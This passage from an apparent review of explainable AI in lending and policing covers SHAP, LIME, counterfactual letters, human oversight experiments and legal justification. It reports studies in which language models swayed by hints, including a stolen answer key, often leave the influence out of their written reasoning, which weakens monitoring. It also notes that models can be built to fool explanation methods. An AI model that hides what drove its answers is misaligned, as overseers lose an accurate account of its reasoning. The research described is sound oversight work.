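Pratama and Tseng gave a small language model the strongest factors and told it to describe how they changed the risk. One applicant had an income of $92,000 and wanted to borrow $92,000 for a business venture. The language model wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans all raised the risk, although all three had lowered it according to the figures. It correctly wrote that renting had raised the risk, but it left out the size of the loan, which had raised it most.

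This was a single case with a small model, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen, but it does show that correct figures and strict instructions are not enough to prevent them. Pratama and Tseng recommend checking automatically that the text mentions only the factors supplied, states the direction of their effects correctly and includes the strongest one. A lender could send a standard letter whenever the text failed a check.

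### Reasons that a language model gives for itself

A general-purpose model can also give reasons for its own answers without a separate explanation method. In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) worry that a police officer might read a model's summary of the risk to someone, followed by a fluent justification, without being able to tell whether the justification describes what produced the summary or is just a plausible story. A police force using a company's model over the internet could not look inside it to check.

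Researchers test these accounts by adding something that could sway the model's answer and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions, then asked each question again with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and another said that the answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted it as influenced and checked whether its written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

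The influence was acknowledged in the reasoning for 69.7% of 10,276 influenced answers, and the rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79% for the stolen answer key but only 54% for the professor's opinion. That difference matters for the police example, because a senior officer's opinion in a case file might sway a model as the professor's opinion did.

Users often see only the final answer, which is less informative than the reasoning. A rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) analysed the same experiment and found that the reasoning and the visible answer diverged in 55.4% of influenced cases.

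The percentages depend on the test and on how the responses are classified. Young's overall figure was 69.7% under one method of classifying the reasoning texts and 82.6% under another applied to the same texts. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 74.8% of the time in Young's test, but only 39% of the time in a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, where the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 25%. Young thinks DeepSeek-R1's results differed partly because the newer hints were more explicit.

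*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by removing one sentence of their reasoning at a time to see whether the answer changed. It concluded that most of the models produced "decorative" reasoning, meaning that individual sentences made little difference to the answer. Two models that had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better. However, the answer may stay the same because other sentences repeat the content of the one removed, so this test alone can't prove that a model's account of its reasoning is false.

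Written reasoning can still be useful to someone monitoring a model. A monitor who reads that the model is using a stolen answer key has learned something important, but learns much less if the reasoning doesn't mention one. An official who relies on the reasoning to justify a decision needs it to be complete, because a missing influence could be the reason the decision was unfair.

### Catching a model's mistakes

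Even a completely accurate explanation may not help people notice when a model is wrong. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), using experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction, while others saw only the inputs and the prediction. Each model used either two or eight facts about the apartment.

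People who saw the workings of the two-fact model were better at predicting its price estimates. But they did not follow those estimates more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at correcting its large mistakes. One apartment, for example, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, which led the model to overestimate its price. The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from how unusual the apartment was. The result is evidence against the expectation that a readable model is easier to oversee, although the participants were not property experts.

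A newer experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), measured responses to correct and incorrect advice separately. Adding written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Explanations can therefore improve results without helping people catch errors. At these rates, if the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, people would decide correctly in 0.699 × 80 + 0.400 × 20 = 64 cases without explanations, and in 0.746 × 80 + 0.377 × 20 = 67 cases with them. The gain comes entirely from people trusting the AI more when it is right. If the AI were right in only 30 cases, people would get about 49 right with or without explanations.

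*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined results from 27 articles and also found a small benefit on average. People did better with explained AI advice than with no help, but only slightly better than with the same kind of advice unexplained. The second comparison covered 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

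Results in medicine are mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* reviewed 13 studies of how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed experiments with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. The AI's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the details of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

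Explanations do help some people with some tasks:

- Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, found that heatmaps helped domain experts with visual inspection.
- Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology reports*, asked 4,302 online participants to classify reports as normal or abnormal. Explanations improved their performance.
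- *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations helped people spot deceptive texts, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative.

The reanalysis suggests that the last two tasks differed because, when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little they could not already see. Heatmaps may work well for a related reason, since an inspector can check the marked spot for a scratch. A loan officer who reads that high debt lowered an estimate can check the debt figure, but not whether the applicant will repay.

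Most experiments also give people little chance to learn when an AI tends to be wrong. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) found that only 10 of 74 studies included conditions in which participants learned the right answers as they went along. Doctors and inspectors who get such feedback might learn to use explanations better. Loan officers would get only some of this feedback, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

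Organisations may do better by keeping people's judgements separate from the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) examined a method in which a person and an AI judge a case independently, and another person breaks the tie if they disagree. The method was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and less accurate in three. Expert dermatologists did no better with explained advice than with plain advice, while independent judgement raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The bank could use this method without explaining its neural network's estimates, but it would need to pay for more staff time.

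### Why developers get more from explanations

Relins and Birks criticize explanations from language models but think explanation methods are useful for building narrower systems. By showing which inputs influence a model most, these methods can reveal that it has learned a coincidence in the data. If SHAP showed that the bank's network gave a lot of weight to applying before noon, a developer could remove the time of day, retrain the network and see whether it still predicted repayment well.

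An imperfect explanation is good enough for this purpose because the developer can test it. If SHAP has exaggerated the importance of the time of day, the developer wastes only a few hours. An auditor with access to the network could run similar tests. But SHAP output that helps a developer can be nearly useless as a reason in a refusal letter, because the applicant can't retrain the network or try other applications on it and has to take the explanation on trust.

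### Explaining a refusal and justifying it

In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) argues that technical explanations are the wrong thing to give borrowers. Methods such as SHAP and LIME describe how a model reached a result. Someone who wants to contest a refusal needs a justification, meaning the facts of the case, the applicable rules and an argument connecting them. Górski thinks EU law already requires this if courts read the right to an explanation broadly.

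Górski compares a bank that buys a credit score to a judge who hears an expert witness. The judge may rely on the expert, but can't justify a ruling just by writing that the expert had decided the matter. In earlier studies that Górski cites, lawyers struggled to use technical explanations, such as text with the most influential words marked, because these explanations looked nothing like the arguments lawyers normally work with.

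A technical explanation from the bank might read "debt, −0.09; job tenure, −0.03". A justification might read "Your debt payments take up 40% of your income. We do not lend to people above one third, because they miss payments much more often. If our figure is wrong, please send us your latest statements." The applicant can dispute the figure, ask for evidence about missed payments or argue that the limit is unreasonable.

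But the neural network has no such limit. It may have approved other people whose debt payments took up 40% of their income, in which case the letter would be false. Górski suggests that language models could eventually write justifications, with logical rules to support them, but Pratama and Tseng's case shows how such a justification could be false. A justification is useful only if the bank applies the stated rule to everyone. The bank could ensure this by making the rule part of the decision, or by checking past decisions against it.

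Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, are more pessimistic. They find that giving reasons in law has four purposes: to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect people's autonomy, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. A judge who must write down reasons may think more carefully, but explaining a model's output afterwards doesn't change that output. They conclude that explanations for the public either fail at or are unsuited to every purpose except strengthening authority.

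A convincing letter explaining a bad decision could discourage someone from challenging it. Research has found that people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a justification that contained no real information.

Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are too quick to discount the idea that having to explain decisions improves them. Having to give reasons does not affect a model, but it may affect the people who choose the model. A bank that had to tell applicants it had refused them for applying after lunch might well stop using the time of application as an input. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues allow for some effect on designers and deployers, but they expect it to be small and do not measure it.

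### "You would have been approved if..."

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change that would have reversed the decision. The bank can find one by rerunning the application with different details, without looking inside the network. The rerun also confirms that the explanation is true of the current network.

Counterfactuals can help people challenge a decision or get a different one. An applicant who paid on time but is told "You would have been approved if you had not missed a payment in March" learns that the bank has the wrong data. In Górski's example, a model would have approved an applicant aged 50 or younger. The applicant can't become younger, but now has evidence of age discrimination. Someone who wants the loan needs to be told about a change they can make, such as cancelling a credit card. Górski calls this advice actionable recourse.

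Many counterfactuals are usually possible, and the bank has to decide which is closest to the applicant's situation. Suppose either cutting debt from 40% to 33% of income or staying in the job for another year would bring approval. If applicants typically differ by 10 percentage points in debt and by five years in job tenure, the debt change is 0.7 of a typical difference and the extra year is 0.2. By this measure, the bank should recommend waiting. But if the applicant could pay off enough debt in three months, that would be quicker.

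The software itself also adds some variation. Sovrano and colleagues gave DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals, top marks for including only relevant facts but the lowest mark for stability, because its answers can change between runs. Such programs may also assume that people can change one fact without affecting others. For example, an applicant who cancels an old credit card to reduce their borrowing might also shorten their credit history.

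A counterfactual also does not show whether the bank's rule is fair. An applicant who learns that lower debt would have brought approval still does not know why the bank set the limit where it did. Górski's justification is meant to provide that reason, and the bank could easily include both the counterfactual and the justification in one letter.

Neither Górski nor Wasserman Rozen and colleagues measured whether any kind of letter leads to more successful challenges. Researchers could test this by giving volunteers invented loan files, some with errors, and randomly assigning each volunteer a list of SHAP values, a counterfactual or a justification. They could then count how many volunteers found the errors and how many challenged correct decisions.

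### Choosing a flattering explanation

A company that explains its own decisions usually has an interest in how they look, and because the methods disagree, it can choose the explanation that suits it. Suppose the bank runs SHAP and LIME with several settings, and the main reason for a refusal is debt in some results and the applicant's postcode in others. Without inventing anything, the bank could send the applicant a letter citing debt and never mention the other results.

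Counterfactual explanations give a similar choice to whoever provides them. It might be true that a bank would have approved a loan if the applicant had less debt, and also if they had a different postcode. A bank worried about accusations of discrimination would rather mention the debt.

Someone could also design a model to mislead these methods. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* cites research showing that SHAP and LIME can produce harmless-looking explanations of a biased model. Both methods test a model on artificial applicants, which the model can treat differently from real ones. The score of 4 out of 5 that Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP for resisting manipulation therefore seems too high.

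An auditor who received only the letters would have little chance of noticing any of this. To check them properly, the auditor would need:

- the version of the model that made the decisions, with permission to run it on any case
- the real applications and decisions, including the approvals
- the explanation method, its settings and the data it used for comparison, with a record of any alternatives the bank tried

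The auditor could then take 100 letters in which the bank promised approval at a lower level of debt, reduce the debt in each application to that level and run the model again. If the model still refused 15 of the applications, probably between 9% and 23% of all such letters were false. To find reasons that the bank had left out, the auditor could change facts that were not in the letters, such as the postcode. Comparing outcomes for real applicants from different groups would avoid the problem of artificial cases.

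It would also help if the bank had to choose its method and settings before seeing the results, and keep them the same for every applicant. The bank could still choose a method that tended to make it look good, but it could no longer pick the most convenient reason for each refusal. None of these checks requires the auditor to read the network's weights, but they require more access than an applicant gets from a letter.
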